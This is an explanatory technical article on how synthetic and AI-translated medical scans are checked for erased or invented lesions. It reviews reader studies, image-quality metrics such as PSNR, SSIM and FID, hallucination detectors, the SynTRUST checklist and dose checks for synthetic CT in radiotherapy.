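The neuroradiologists also rated their diagnostic confidence on a four-point scale, averaging 3.19 for synthetic images and 3.26 for real ones. These ratings do not measure whether a synthetic image showed that patient's tumour correctly. A separate test provides some evidence on that point, because a program predicted tumour firmness, which surgeons had recorded during the operation, about as well from the synthetic images as from the real ones.

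Readers did somewhat better with chest X-rays. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested images from two general-purpose AI models. Four radiologists recognized 45.0% of the synthetic images and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for synthetic. They recognized 56.1% of the images a model made from a text description alone, but only 34.0% when the model also received a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age and added the disease to it.

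This matters for translation, which also starts from a real scan and keeps most of its anatomy. The readers did better when they saw a real X-ray with the same disease beside an image they had missed, but a hospital that relies on a translated scan usually has no real one to put next to it.

Errors that reveal a synthetic image can also have little to do with the disease. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* reports that four readers had an average accuracy of 0.477 in telling real from synthetic scans, which included scans with and without signs of bone metastases. Only six of the 400 scans were correctly identified as synthetic by all four readers, and the signs they mentioned included deformed feet. A scan with normal feet could still show a metastasis that the patient does not have.

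### Telling correct from incorrect

To test whether a translated scan is correct, researchers need to ask readers for a diagnosis and compare it with the truth. Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, did this with deliberately altered breast X-rays. They trained CycleGAN on 680 mammograms from 334 patients, with healthy breasts in one domain and suspected cancers in the other. This extreme prevalence mismatch was intentional.

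The network learned to alter brightness and contrast first, then the amount of glandular tissue, and only later individual masses. It tended to put new masses on top of existing structures, such as islands of breast tissue. Added masses generally looked more realistic than areas where it had removed them.

Three radiologists rated how likely each image was to show cancer and whether the network had altered it. They first saw 60 images of 256 by 256 pixels, then 72 of 512 by 408 pixels. Half of each set was altered. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which for cancer is the probability that a reader rates a random cancer image as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The original diagnosis counted as correct even for altered images. The first two rows list the readers in the same order, and the last row is sorted by size.

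| AUC of the three readers | Smaller images | Larger images |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer, original images | 0.67, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.77, 0.78, 0.84 |
| Finding cancer, altered images | 0.69, 0.77, 0.63 | 0.59, 0.69, 0.60 |
| Spotting altered images | 0.48, 0.50, 0.66 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.97 |

On the smaller images, only the most accurate reader did worse when the network had altered them, and only that reader could spot the alterations better than chance. On the larger images, all three readers found cancer less reliably after alteration. The drop was statistically significant for the three combined (p = 0.008), but for only one of them individually.

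Radiologists can recognize a synthetic image and still misread it, as the larger images show most clearly. The radiologists could nearly always tell which of these images the network had altered, partly because it left grid-like artefacts and partly because they knew what to look for. Yet their AUC for cancer on those images was only 0.59 to 0.69, because recognizing the alteration did not restore the missing information.

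The alterations did not always convince the readers. If they had, readers would have rated the erased cancers as healthy and the healthy breasts as cancerous, and the AUC would have fallen towards 0. The AUC values were slightly above 0.5, so the ratings still followed the true diagnosis to some extent. Clinical mammograms also have a resolution about a hundred times higher than the study's images. The results therefore show that CycleGAN can mislead radiologists, but not how often it would do so in a clinic.

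A newer study shows that readers can miss disease even when they see nothing false. In *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*, Zormpas-Petridis, Kalantar and colleagues (2026) trained a CycleGAN to imitate images taken after an injection of iodine-based contrast agent. They used matched images from 100 patients, so prevalence mismatch can't explain the errors. Three radiologists looked for lesions in 63 breasts, 37 of which had one, and read the real and synthetic versions at least two weeks apart.

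The radiologists were asked to report false enhancement and artificial structures, and they reported none. But their average sensitivity, the share of lesions they found, fell from 87.4% on the real images to 72.1% on the synthetic ones. The missed lesions were present in the synthetic images but fainter against the background. Specificity, the share of healthy breasts they correctly called healthy, barely changed, from 92.3% to 90.0%.

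The readers could see no hallucinations, as Xia and colleagues define the term, in this network's images. The network still caused them to miss 17 more lesions across the 111 readings of breasts with a lesion. They could miss even more in practice, because the input images were taken after the injection and may have contained traces of the contrast agent.

### MAE, PSNR and SSIM

Image-quality scores are cheaper than reader studies and give the same answer each time. Most compare the translation $t$ with a reference scan $r$ of the same patient, pixel by pixel. For an image with $N$ pixels, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE) are

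$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |t_i - r_i|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (t_i - r_i)^2$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE relative to the intensity range $L$, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Suppose a slice of 256 by 256 pixels has a PSNR of 27 dB, which corresponds to an MSE of 0.0020 when $L = 1$. The network then erases a round lesion 10 pixels wide, about 9 mm on a 240 mm slice. The lesion covers 79 of the 65,536 pixels, and each is now wrong by 0.5. This adds $79 \times 0.25 / 65{,}536 \approx 0.0003$ to the MSE and lowers the PSNR by only 0.6 dB. The MAE rises by 0.0006.

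| Change to the translated slice | Added MSE | Fall in PSNR from 27 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion 10 pixels wide erased, error 0.5 | 0.00030 | 0.6 dB |
| Lesion 5 pixels wide erased, error 0.5 | 0.00008 | 0.2 dB |
| Faint lesion 10 pixels wide erased, error 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.1 dB |
| Whole slice 1.7% too bright | 0.00030 | 0.6 dB |

The last row assumes that the other errors average out to zero. In that case, a change in brightness that no radiologist would notice lowers the PSNR as much as the loss of a clear lesion. Averaging over patients hides the loss further. If the network erased such a lesion in one patient out of ten, the average PSNR would fall by 0.06 dB. In Moriakov and colleagues' brain experiment, the PSNR varied by 0.8 dB when they changed only the weight of the identity loss.

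A slice can lose a lesion and still meet the thresholds for a good score. In the pituitary study, Wu and colleagues treat an MSE below 80, on a scale of 0 to 255, as ideal and a PSNR above 30 dB as high quality. One of their three kinds of synthetic image had an average MSE of 31.4 and a PSNR of 33.2 dB. If a 256 by 256 slice with those scores lost the 10-pixel lesion, its MSE would rise to about 51 and its PSNR would fall to about 31 dB, so it would still meet both thresholds.

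The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For a window with average brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{tr}$ between the images,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_t\mu_r + C_1)(2\sigma_{tr} + C_2)}{(\mu_t^2 + \mu_r^2 + C_1)(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_r^2 + C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$ keep the calculation stable. Identical windows score 1, and the final score is the average over all windows. SSIM falls sharply in windows that touch a missing lesion, but few windows do. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels, about 380 would touch the 10-pixel lesion. Even if SSIM fell from 0.9 to 0 in all of them, the average over the slice would fall by only 0.005.

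The choice of intensity range $L$ can affect PSNR and SSIM far more than the lesion does. MRI has no fixed intensity scale, so researchers have to choose $L$. Doubling it without changing the images adds 6 dB to the PSNR. If the images run from 0 to 1 but the software assumes $L = 255$, the constants in the SSIM formula dominate the result, and two unrelated images can score 0.997.

### Which errors the scores detect

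Dohmen and colleagues tested which errors each score detects, using contrast-enhanced T1 slices from 100 people with brain tumours. They distorted the slices in 11 ways, each at five strengths. One distortion mirrored part of one half of the brain onto the other. Since most patients had a tumour on one side only, this either added a second tumour or removed the real one.

Most scores barely changed when tumours were added or missing. Among the ordinary scores, the ones that changed most were PSNR and normalized mutual information, which measures how well the brightness of one image predicts that of the other. The Dice score, which compared a tumour-outlining program's outlines on the distorted and original images, fell clearly.

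By contrast, nearly all the scores fell sharply when the researchers shifted the image, and a shift of only 2.4 pixels made a clear difference. A shift of that size rarely matters for a diagnosis, but it is common when the translation and the reference come from different scans. Blurring, which can hide small lesions, hardly affected most scores. The usual scores can therefore be better for a well-aligned image with a missing tumour than for a correct one that is slightly out of place.

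The same kind of reversal occurred in Delfino and colleagues' MRI example, where the eightfold AI reconstruction had lost the lesion but had a lower pixel error than the fourfold conventional one, which still showed it. Image scores also correlate only weakly with errors in radiotherapy dose.

Dohmen and colleagues advise against PSNR, mainly because it depends heavily on how researchers scale the brightness. They recommend combining several scores and adding a segmentation test, after checking that the segmentation program works on real scans. However, a review they cite found that 61% of studies that synthesize MR images used PSNR and 84% used SSIM.

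Their experiment covered only one type of MRI, and copying half a brain changes healthy tissue as well as the tumour. A smaller, more selective change would probably be even harder for the scores to detect. For example, *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images* found subtle changes within the lesion in synthetic brain scans with high PSNR and SSIM.

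### FID compares collections, not patients

MAE, PSNR and SSIM all need a reference scan of the same patient, which unpaired collections lack. Developers therefore often use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the score that Song and colleagues used for their coronary images. A network, usually one trained on everyday photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. FID then compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features in the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) collections:

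$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID gives no score for an individual image, as *M3-Score* (2026) points out, so it can't identify a patient whose tumour is missing from the translated scan. If a network erased tumours from some patients and added equally realistic ones to others, the FID could stay the same.

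When there is a prevalence mismatch, FID can even reward the error. Suppose that the only feature is 1 for an image with a tumour and 0 for one without, and that 50% of source scans and 10% of target scans show a tumour. A faithful translation has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the real target scans have 0.1 and 0.3. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations:

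$$(0.5 - 0.1)^2 + (0.5 - 0.3)^2 = 0.20$$

A network that erases 80% of the tumours gets a perfect score of 0. Real FID uses many features, and a small tumour may hardly affect any of them, so erasing it might improve the score only slightly. But a developer who picks the model with the lowest FID selects for the same match between collections that the discriminator enforces during training.

In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested how FID and other scores that need no reference respond to changes in real tumours. They blurred the edges of tumours in BraTS scans, or altered the brightness inside them, at increasing strengths. FID and nearly all the other scores hardly changed, although FID rose strongly when they added random noise to whole images.

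They also used a tumour-outlining program and a second network that estimated how accurate its outlines were. The estimated accuracy fell from 0.948 to 0.845 with the strongest blurring and to 0.881 with the strongest change in brightness. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the estimate came from a network and not from experts' outlines. But it fell steadily as the changes grew, so it is a more useful warning than a score that did not move.

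Evidence is mixed on whether image-quality scores work better with features from a network trained on medical scans. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) compared scores on deliberately damaged collections of CT scans and chest X-rays. On X-rays, scores using features learned from medical images detected brightness shifts earlier, but those using features learned from everyday photographs were more sensitive to poor image quality and implausible anatomy. Across 233 settings, no score detected every type of failure.

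Combining scores helped when the added score measured what the error had changed. For brightness errors in CT, FID alone predicted severity poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.124. Adding a measure based on the average Hounsfield value of the left lung raised $R^2$ to 0.898. The researchers could choose a suitable measure because they knew which error they had introduced, but a hospital that receives a translated scan does not know in advance which structure might be wrong.

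## Which tests can show that clinical content survived?

The most direct test compares the lesions in a translated scan with those in a real target scan of the same patient. Developers choose unpaired translation when they lack such pairs, but testing needs far fewer pairs than training. A hospital that can't do both types of scan on thousands of patients may still be able to do them on a hundred. Tests that need fewer pairs, or none, can expose some errors, but a network can pass any of them and still add or erase lesions.

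### Comparing lesions one by one

Researchers set aside patients who have had both kinds of scan and keep them out of training. The test then has four steps:

1. The network translates each patient's source scan.
2. A radiologist outlines the lesions on the real target scans.
3. A radiologist outlines the lesions on the translated scans without seeing the real ones.
4. A program matches outlines that overlap. A lesion that appears only on the real scan has been erased, and one that appears only on the translated scan has been added.

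Suppose 60 patients have 90 lesions on their real scans, and the translated scans show 81 of these plus six that are not on the real scans. The network has erased 10% of the lesions and added one for every ten patients. If eight of the nine erased lesions were among the 20 smaller than 8 mm, the network erased 40% of the small lesions and 1.4% of the rest, a difference that the overall rate does not show.

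Even if all 30 lesions in a test survive translation, the true loss rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, researchers need 59 lesions with no losses, and to show that it is below 1%, they need 299. Radiologists also disagree about real scans, so researchers need a second reading of those scans to measure how many mismatches would occur without translation.

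Comparing a translated scan with a real scan of the same patient tests only the conditions that the patients have and that the readers look for. Disease can also change between the two scans, and poor alignment can keep outlines of the same lesion from overlapping. For translation between scanners, traveling subjects (people scanned on each machine) avoid most of these problems, but few of these subjects are ill.

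Checking individual cases can reveal errors that average scores hide. *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images*, published in September 2026, tested three networks that generate a contrast-enhanced T1 scan from ordinary T1, T2 and FLAIR scans of patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour. One network drew a bright ring, a sign of a high-grade tumour, around a low-grade tumour. All three almost entirely missed a small lesion at the back of the brain. In a patient who had had surgery to remove a tumour, all three missed a small bright area near the edge of the cavity, which was a possible sign of recurrence and the most important finding for the patient's treatment.

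The networks were trained on paired scans, so unpaired training did not cause these errors. Medical physicists, not radiologists reading blind, judged the images, and the cases are examples that don't show how often such errors occur.

### Running the downstream task

A cheaper test is to run the translated scans through a program that outlines, detects or grades disease, then compare its results with experts' labels. For synthetic CT, the equivalent test is to recalculate the radiation dose.

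Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues trained a program to outline tumours on real T2 scans, then ran it, without retraining, on T2 scans generated from T1. The test patients had real scans of both types, although one of the CycleGANs had been trained on unpaired slices. The Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.86 on real T2, 0.85 on images from a diffusion model, 0.83 with paired CycleGAN and 0.78 with unpaired CycleGAN. The standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.05, so the drop for unpaired training is fairly large but the other differences are small.

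The Dice score can also be high when a lesion is missing. If a patient has a tumour of 50 cm³ and a separate lesion of 0.5 cm³, a program that outlines the tumour perfectly and misses the lesion scores 0.995. An average Dice score of 0.78 could therefore come from slightly wrong borders everywhere or from several missing lesions.

The result also depends on whether the task needs the translated image. In the glioma study, the outlining program received the synthetic contrast-enhanced scan together with the three real scans the network had made it from.

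| Contrast-enhanced image supplied | Whole tumour (Dice) | Tumour core (Dice) | Enhancing tumour (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.656 | 0.434 |
| Real | 0.878 | 0.822 | 0.745 |
| Synthetic, neural field | 0.871 | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| Synthetic, diffusion model | 0.874 | 0.707 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic, both combined | 0.876 | 0.732 | 0.739 |

The program outlined the whole tumour almost equally well without a contrast-enhanced image, so a badly wrong synthetic image could have passed that test. Outlining the enhancing tumour, the part that contrast agent reveals, is a much better test. The diffusion model did far worse than the neural field on this test, although its images had a higher PSNR (25.1 dB against 24.3 dB).

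The combined model came within 0.006 of the real images for the enhancing tumour, yet it was one of the networks that missed the possible recurrence. The researchers had trained a separate outlining program for each kind of image, and such a program can learn to correct for a consistent error, such as enhancement that is always too faint. It could in principle also use a hidden signal that a radiologist can't see. Training the program on real scans only, as Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues did, tests whether the translated image can replace a real one, but that program may also fail because of harmless differences in texture.

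Grading was even less sensitive to the use of synthetic images. Classifiers that used measured tumour features to separate high-grade from low-grade tumours had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.87 with synthetic images and 0.88 with real ones. A deep network had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.82 with either kind. None of the differences between real and synthetic images was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the images are interchangeable. The feature-based classifier correctly recognized 47% of the low-grade tumours with images from the combined model, compared with 60% with real images. It would therefore have labelled about ten more of the 76 low-grade patients as high-grade.

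Xia and colleagues add that the programs make errors of their own, which can confuse the comparison. Doctors can take the programs' place, but this is slow. Xia and colleagues suggest that doctors rate each image on a five-point scale, draw a box around each suspected false feature, and describe it briefly.

### Changing how common the disease is

A prevalence stress test measures how much a network's errors depend on the mixture of patients in its training data. As in Cohen, Luck and Honari's experiment, researchers train the network several times with different shares of diseased scans and test every version on the same patients. If the fractions of erased and added lesions follow the formula for prevalence mismatch, distribution matching is overriding the content of the patients' scans. If the fractions are the same for every version, the other losses or the architecture are preserving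 that content.

The mixtures should cover the mismatches that are plausible for the disease. If 2% of the source scans show the disease, testing shares of 1%, 2% and 4% in the target scans is more informative than testing 0%, 50% and 100%. Several training runs at each mixture would separate the trend from chance. At the 52 hours that Wolterink and colleagues needed for one model, five mixtures with three runs each would take about a month on one graphics processor.

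Tests for lesions that are visible in the source scan don't require target scans of the test patients. Translations should show tumours in patients who have them and not in healthy patients. Researchers can also add a simulated lesion of known size to a source scan and check whether it appears in the translation, though the reliability of this test depends on the quality of the simulation.

A simpler version keeps the network fixed and calculates what its error rates would mean at different hospitals. Suppose that it erases 5% of tumours and adds a tumour to 1% of healthy scans:

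| Tumours per 1,000 scans | Tumours erased | Tumours added | Share of displayed tumours that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 51% |

Nearly every tumour the same network shows would be real in a cancer centre, but only half would be real in a screening programme. Testing only on cancer patients would not reveal this.

Stress tests can't cover a disease without labels. The retrained versions also show how the method behaves, not which errors the finished network makes.

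### Scanning Fourier ring correlation

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the FDA compare small patches of the AI output with the same patches of a reference scan to avoid the weakness of whole-image scores. They designed the method for sharpened or reconstructed images.

The method rests on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. Patterns of equal fineness form a ring around the centre of the transform. For each ring $q_i$, the Fourier ring correlation measures how well the two patches agree:

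$$\mathrm{FRC}(q_i) = \frac{\sum_{q \in q_i} \hat f_1(q)\,\hat f_2^*(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat f_1(q)|^2 \;\sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat f_2(q)|^2}}$$

Here $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the transforms of the two patches, and the star marks the complex conjugate. The value is 1 if the patches match at that level of detail and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Real patches usually have similar broad patterns but differ in the finest ones, which are mostly noise, so the curve falls as the detail gets finer.

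The software records the frequency $x_c$ at which the curve drops below a fixed level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI. A false structure makes the curve drop early. To decide what counts as early, experts mark $k$ patches in a tuning set that definitely contain false features, and the hallucination threshold $x_h$ goes just above the highest of their values:

$$x_h = \max\big(x_c^{(1)}, \ldots, x_c^{(k)}\big) + \epsilon$$

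If the marked patches have values of 0.24, 0.29 and 0.35, the threshold is just above 0.35, so a new patch at 0.31 gets a red box and one at 0.45 does not. A higher threshold flags more patches, including more correct ones.

For CT, Kc and colleagues tested a network that restores images after a fourfold loss of resolution, the same network that drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one. Tuning gave a threshold of 0.35 per millimetre, which they relaxed to 0.33, corresponding to patterns that repeat every 3 mm. The software flagged 451 of 12,032 patches (3.7%) in CT images of the kind used for training, and 787 (6.5%) in sharper images new to the network. A more advanced network raised the PSNR on the familiar kind from 36.7 to 39.9 dB, but flagged patches rose to 502. Some of the additional flags may be false alarms.

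The MRI test used four children's brain scans and discarded part of the data to imitate faster scanning. A neural network trained on adults' scans and an older non-AI method were then used to repair the images. The table compares the flags with SSIM, where higher is better, and with the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ and where lower should be better.

| MRI reconstruction | Flagged patches (of 196) | SSIM | Hellinger distance |
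|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all data, conventional | 2 | 0.96 | 0.264 |
| Half the data, conventional | 22 | 0.95 | 0.240 |
| A third of the data, conventional | 60 | 0.92 | 0.233 |
| A third of the data, neural network | 43 | 0.93 | 0.230 |
| A third of the data, older non-AI repair | 42 | 0.93 | 0.223 |

The number of flags rose as data went missing, and neither repair method reduced it to near the complete scan's level. SSIM scores barely differed between the versions. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged patches with the researchers found that the vast majority contained real anomalies, such as thickened grey matter or a missing fold.

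The evidence is limited because the CT test covered one patient, who also supplied the five tuning images. The method missed some altered structures in the MRI scans, and on CT it sometimes detected a false feature only in a neighbouring slice. Kc and colleagues leave a full reader study of correct and false alarms to future work. Whether the method flags anything also depends on the threshold. On CT images reconstructed from few X-ray views, a threshold of 0.33 flagged nothing, while 0.50 with smaller patches flagged several errors that a medical officer confirmed.

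Multiplying a patch by a constant also leaves the correlation unchanged. If a lesion is the only structure in a patch, halving its contrast therefore hardly affects the correlation, although radiologists could then miss the lesion.

Translating between types of scan also creates an alignment problem. A restored image lines up exactly with its reference because both come from the same measurements, but a synthetic CT and a real one come from different sessions and may not line up. If two otherwise identical images are 0.7 mm apart and their patterns run evenly in all directions, the correlation at a spatial frequency of 0.33 per millimetre falls to 0.5, so the software would flag correct patches. Warping one image to fit the other would help, but it could also hide a change in a lesion's size. According to the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*,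 sFRC could find hallucinations in MRI-to-CT translation, but nobody has yet validated it for that purpose.

### The hallucination index

The hallucination index reduces the comparison between an AI image and its reference to one number, the Hellinger distance. For two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, it is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\;dx}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. AI images are often less noisy than real ones, which would increase the distance in a direct comparison. The method therefore first adds random noise to the reference until its signal-to-noise ratio matches that of the AI image. Xia and colleagues call the result a "zero-hallucination reference". The distance is sensitive to rare, extreme values, so it suits detecting false hot spots in PET.

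Small lesions barely change a distance computed over a whole image. For example, a distance that compares pixel brightness values might start at 0.23. If a network adds a 79-pixel lesion, with a brightness found nowhere else, to a slice of 256 by 256 pixels, the distance rises to 0.231. In a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, the same lesion would raise it to 0.249. Xia and colleagues also recommend smaller regions. A distance based only on brightness values would not change if the lesion moved to another organ.

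The MRI results above show a more basic failure, since the scan with nearly all the data had the worst Hellinger distance, and the distance improved as flagged errors accumulated. Xia and colleagues add that nobody knows which value is clinically unacceptable, that the added noise doesn't behave like PET noise, and that the index counts a false spot in the liver the same as one in the bowel, where it matters less for diagnosis. In their example, the index was higher for a PET-denoising network that produced clearer images but more false features, so the index can help compare two methods on the same scans.

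### Checks without a reference scan

A hospital using a network usually has only the source scan and the translation, so one option is to train a second program to recognise errors. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a detector for restored images that was trained on 4,350 examples, some with artificial errors and some without. It examines the output together with the original measurement. Its AUC was 0.91 for errors that contradict the measurement, 0.77 for errors consistent with it, and 0.73 on real network outputs.

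The drop for consistent errors matters for translation because, if the network adds a detail that the source scan did not record, the detector has no evidence against it. Xia and colleagues describe a similar system for translated images, AQuA, whose developers introduced errors into images and had people label each one as acceptable or unacceptable. Either type of detector may miss errors that were not among its examples.

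Another option is to check whether the input scan resembles the training scans. An unfamiliar-input detector stores features of patches from the training scans and measures how far the features of each patch in a new scan are from the closest stored features. A large distance suggests that the network was not trained on similar patches.

Kim and colleagues' local diffusion method uses such a detector to generate a tumour region separately from the rest of the brain. It splits the source scan into two masked images using the detector's map of the unfamiliar region, then generates a target image from each. In the last steps, it merges the two parts and smooths the boundary. The researchers chose to merge late because they found that false structures form early and midway through generation, while the final steps mostly refine the image. Merging earlier gave more realistic images but less accurate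 content.

Kim and colleagues state that the method reduces misdiagnosis by 40%. The figure appears to come from the gain of about 0.40 in the tumour-outlining program's Dice score. The experiment measured the overlap of outlines, not doctors' diagnoses, so it doesn't show that 40% fewer patients would be misdiagnosed. The automatic tumour detector also limits the result, since the score rose from 0.590 to 0.670 when the researchers replaced its map with hand-drawn outlines.

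This check addresses only lesions that are new to the network. If a CycleGAN was trained on source scans with tumours and healthier target scans, a detector based on those source scans would not flag a new patient's tumour, even if the network then erased it. Checking the output has a similar weakness. The neural hallucination precursor, which Xia and colleagues review, compares the network's internal features with a stored bank of reliable ones, but healthy-looking tissue in place of a tumour may produce features close to those in the bank.

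### Ranking methods without the correct answer

No-gold-standard evaluation compares several methods on the same patients when the true values are unknown. It assumes that method $k$ measures a quantity $a_p$ in patient $p$, such as tracer uptake in a tumour, with a linear error:

$$y_{pk} = u_k\,a_p + v_k + \varepsilon_{pk}$$

The slope $u_k$ shows how strongly the measurement responds to the true value, $v_k$ is a constant offset, and $\varepsilon_{pk}$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The technique assumes that the true values follow a four-parameter beta distribution, which can be bell-like or skewed. Software finds the parameters that make the observed measurements most probable and ranks the methods by $\sigma_k/u_k$, the noise-to-slope ratio. A method with slope 0.9 and noise 0.3 (ratio 0.33) ranks above one with slope 0.5 and noise 0.25 (ratio 0.50), even though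 the second is less noisy.

Xia and colleagues warn that generative networks may break the linear assumption. Erasing a tumour breaks it, because the erased tumour measures the same as normal tissue whatever its true uptake. The ranking is also of little use for detecting errors that all the methods share. If every method replaced a lesion diameter $x$ with $30 - x$, a mirrored distribution of true diameters would fit the data equally well. The approach can help choose the more precise of several methods that already work, but it can't show that any of them preserved a particular patient's lesion.

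### Why repeated runs can agree on an error

An uncertainty map shows how much several translations of one scan differ at each pixel. A diffusion model can produce these translations from different random starting points. CycleGAN always gives the same output for a given scan, so researchers have to train several networks or alter the input slightly to get different translations.

Let $y$ be the correct value of a pixel. The output of run $k$ is

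$$G_k(x) = y + b(x) + n_k(x)$$

where $n_k$ is the error that varies between runs and $b$ is the error common to all of them. The spread between runs depends only on $n_k$, so no number of runs can reveal $b$.

Suppose a lesion should have a brightness of 0.90 and the surrounding tissue 0.40. Five networks trained on the same mismatched collections give 0.41, 0.39, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.38 at that spot. All five have erased the lesion and are wrong by about 0.5, yet their standard deviation is only 0.02, so agreement between networks doesn't show that the lesion survived. The shared training data and objective bias every run in the same direction, particularly for faint lesions, which are the easiest to erase.

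Averaging the runs has the same limit. If one network in five adds a false lesion with a contrast of 0.5, averaging reduces that contrast to 0.1. Xia and colleagues recommend averaging to reduce hallucinations, but it would fade a real lesion just as much if only one network in five preserved it. A large spread between runs is a good reason to obtain a real scan, which may still be needed when the spread is small.

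### SynTRUST's 26 measures

SynTRUST is a checklist by Osuala and colleagues for judging how rigorously a study has validated synthetic medical images. It groups 26 measures under five principles and rates each as essential, desirable or recommended.

| Principle | Essential | Desirable | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | Large enough test set; several metrics | Repeated runs; fair comparison method; varied test set without leaked training data | Significance tests; removal of components one by one; smaller training sets |
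| Reproducibility | Detailed account of the design | Public data; public code | Public model weights |
| Usefulness | Test on a clinical task | Image quality measured and related to task results | Clinicians' assessment; check that outputs are varied |
| Scalability | Realistic clinical data | Several datasets | Results for each centre; several tasks; robustness to shifts, including prevalence |
| Tenability | Outputs match the requested conditions | Analysis of bias | Analysis of hallucinations; fairness; privacy |

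Osuala and colleagues applied the 14 essential and desirable measures to 16 promising studies of cancer imaging. Eleven met all six essential measures, and the other five each missed one. Results were weaker on the desirable measures. Eight studies lacked repeated runs, 11 had no public code and 15 had no analysis of bias. Cohen and colleagues' prevalence experiment was one of the 16, and the measures it missed included repeated runs.

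The ratings are better suited to judging general research quality than the safety of translated scans. Checks for hallucinations and shifts in prevalence have the lowest rating, and the assessment of the 16 studies left out all measures with that rating. A study could therefore meet every essential and desirable measure without anyone checking whether the network adds or erases tumours. The suggested minimum of more than 30 test cases is also small, since a network that erased one tumour in 20 would have a 21% chance of erasing none of 30 test tumours.

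### What each test needs and misses

| Test | Data needed | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion-by-lesion comparison | Real target scans of the test patients, experts' outlines | Rare diseases; findings that nobody looked for |
| Downstream task | Labelled test scans, a program that works on real scans | Small lesions; errors that other inputs compensate for |
| Prevalence stress test | Disease labels in both collections, repeated training | Unlabelled diseases; errors specific to the finished network |
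| sFRC | Closely aligned reference scans, examples of false patches | Fainter lesions; errors finer than the threshold |
| Hallucination index | Reference scans with matched noise | Small or displaced lesions |
| Trained error detector | Many images with labelled errors | Errors consistent with the source scan; new kinds of error |
| Unfamiliar-input check | The network's training scans | Familiar lesions that the network erases |
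| Uncertainty map | Several runs or networks | Errors common to all runs |
| No-gold-standard evaluation | Several methods applied to the same patients | Shared errors; errors in individual patients |

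## How is synthetic CT for radiotherapy checked?

Hospitals check a synthetic CT by calculating the same treatment plan on it and on a real CT of the same patient, then comparing the two doses. Radiotherapy is unusual among the uses of translation because physicists can calculate how an image error would affect the treatment. For photon treatment, the best networks now give nearly the same dose as a real CT, but they do clearly worse for protons. Almost all of this evidence comes from networks trained on paired scans. A network can also pass the dose test even if it has erased a lesion.

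### What a wrong bone or air pocket does

Planning software calculates how much energy each beam deposits along its path through the patient. It uses the Hounsfield values to work out the tissue's electron density for photon beams (high-energy X-rays) and a related property, stopping power, for proton beams. Because bone and air look alike on MRI, a network can mistake one for the other.

Suppose a network fills a 1 cm air space in a sinus with bone 1.5 times as dense as water. The dose calculation then includes the equivalent of an extra 1.5 cm of water in the beam's path. A typical photon beam loses roughly 4% of its dose per centimetre of water, so the calculated dose behind the sinus is about 6% too low. But photon plans use beams from many directions, and if only one of nine equal beams crosses the sinus, the calculated dose to the tumour is only about 0.7% too low.

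Protons release most of their energy just before they stop, at a depth that depends on their starting energy. The false bone makes the calculated stopping point 15 mm too shallow. A planner working from this scan would raise the energy to reach the tumour, and because the patient's sinus contains air, the protons would overshoot by 15 mm into healthy tissue. If the network instead draws bone as air, the protons stop before they reach the far side of the tumour.

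| Error in the synthetic CT | Change in depth, as water | Calculated dose of one photon beam | Calculated proton stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm of air drawn as bone | 15 mm more | 6% too low | 15 mm too shallow |
| 1 cm of bone drawn as air | 15 mm less | 6% too high | 15 mm too deep |
| 3 cm bleed in the brain drawn as normal tissue | 0.9 mm less | 0.4% too high | 0.9 mm too deep |

The last row assumes about 65 HU for fresh blood and 35 HU for brain tissue. A radiologist would consider the missing bleed a serious error, but it hardly changes the dose.

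### Planning from MRI alone

MRI-only planning spares the patient a CT scan. It also removes the need to align a CT with the MRI on which doctors outline the tumour, a step where any misalignment moves the outline. Staff also use the synthetic CT as the reference for positioning the patient before each treatment session.

A German taskforce sets conditions for using synthetic CT in *Quality requirements for MRI simulation in cranial stereotactic radiotherapy*. Staff must reproduce the treatment position exactly on the MRI scanner. They must also make sure the patient doesn't move between the sequences used for the synthetic CT and those used to outline the tumour, or correct for any movement.

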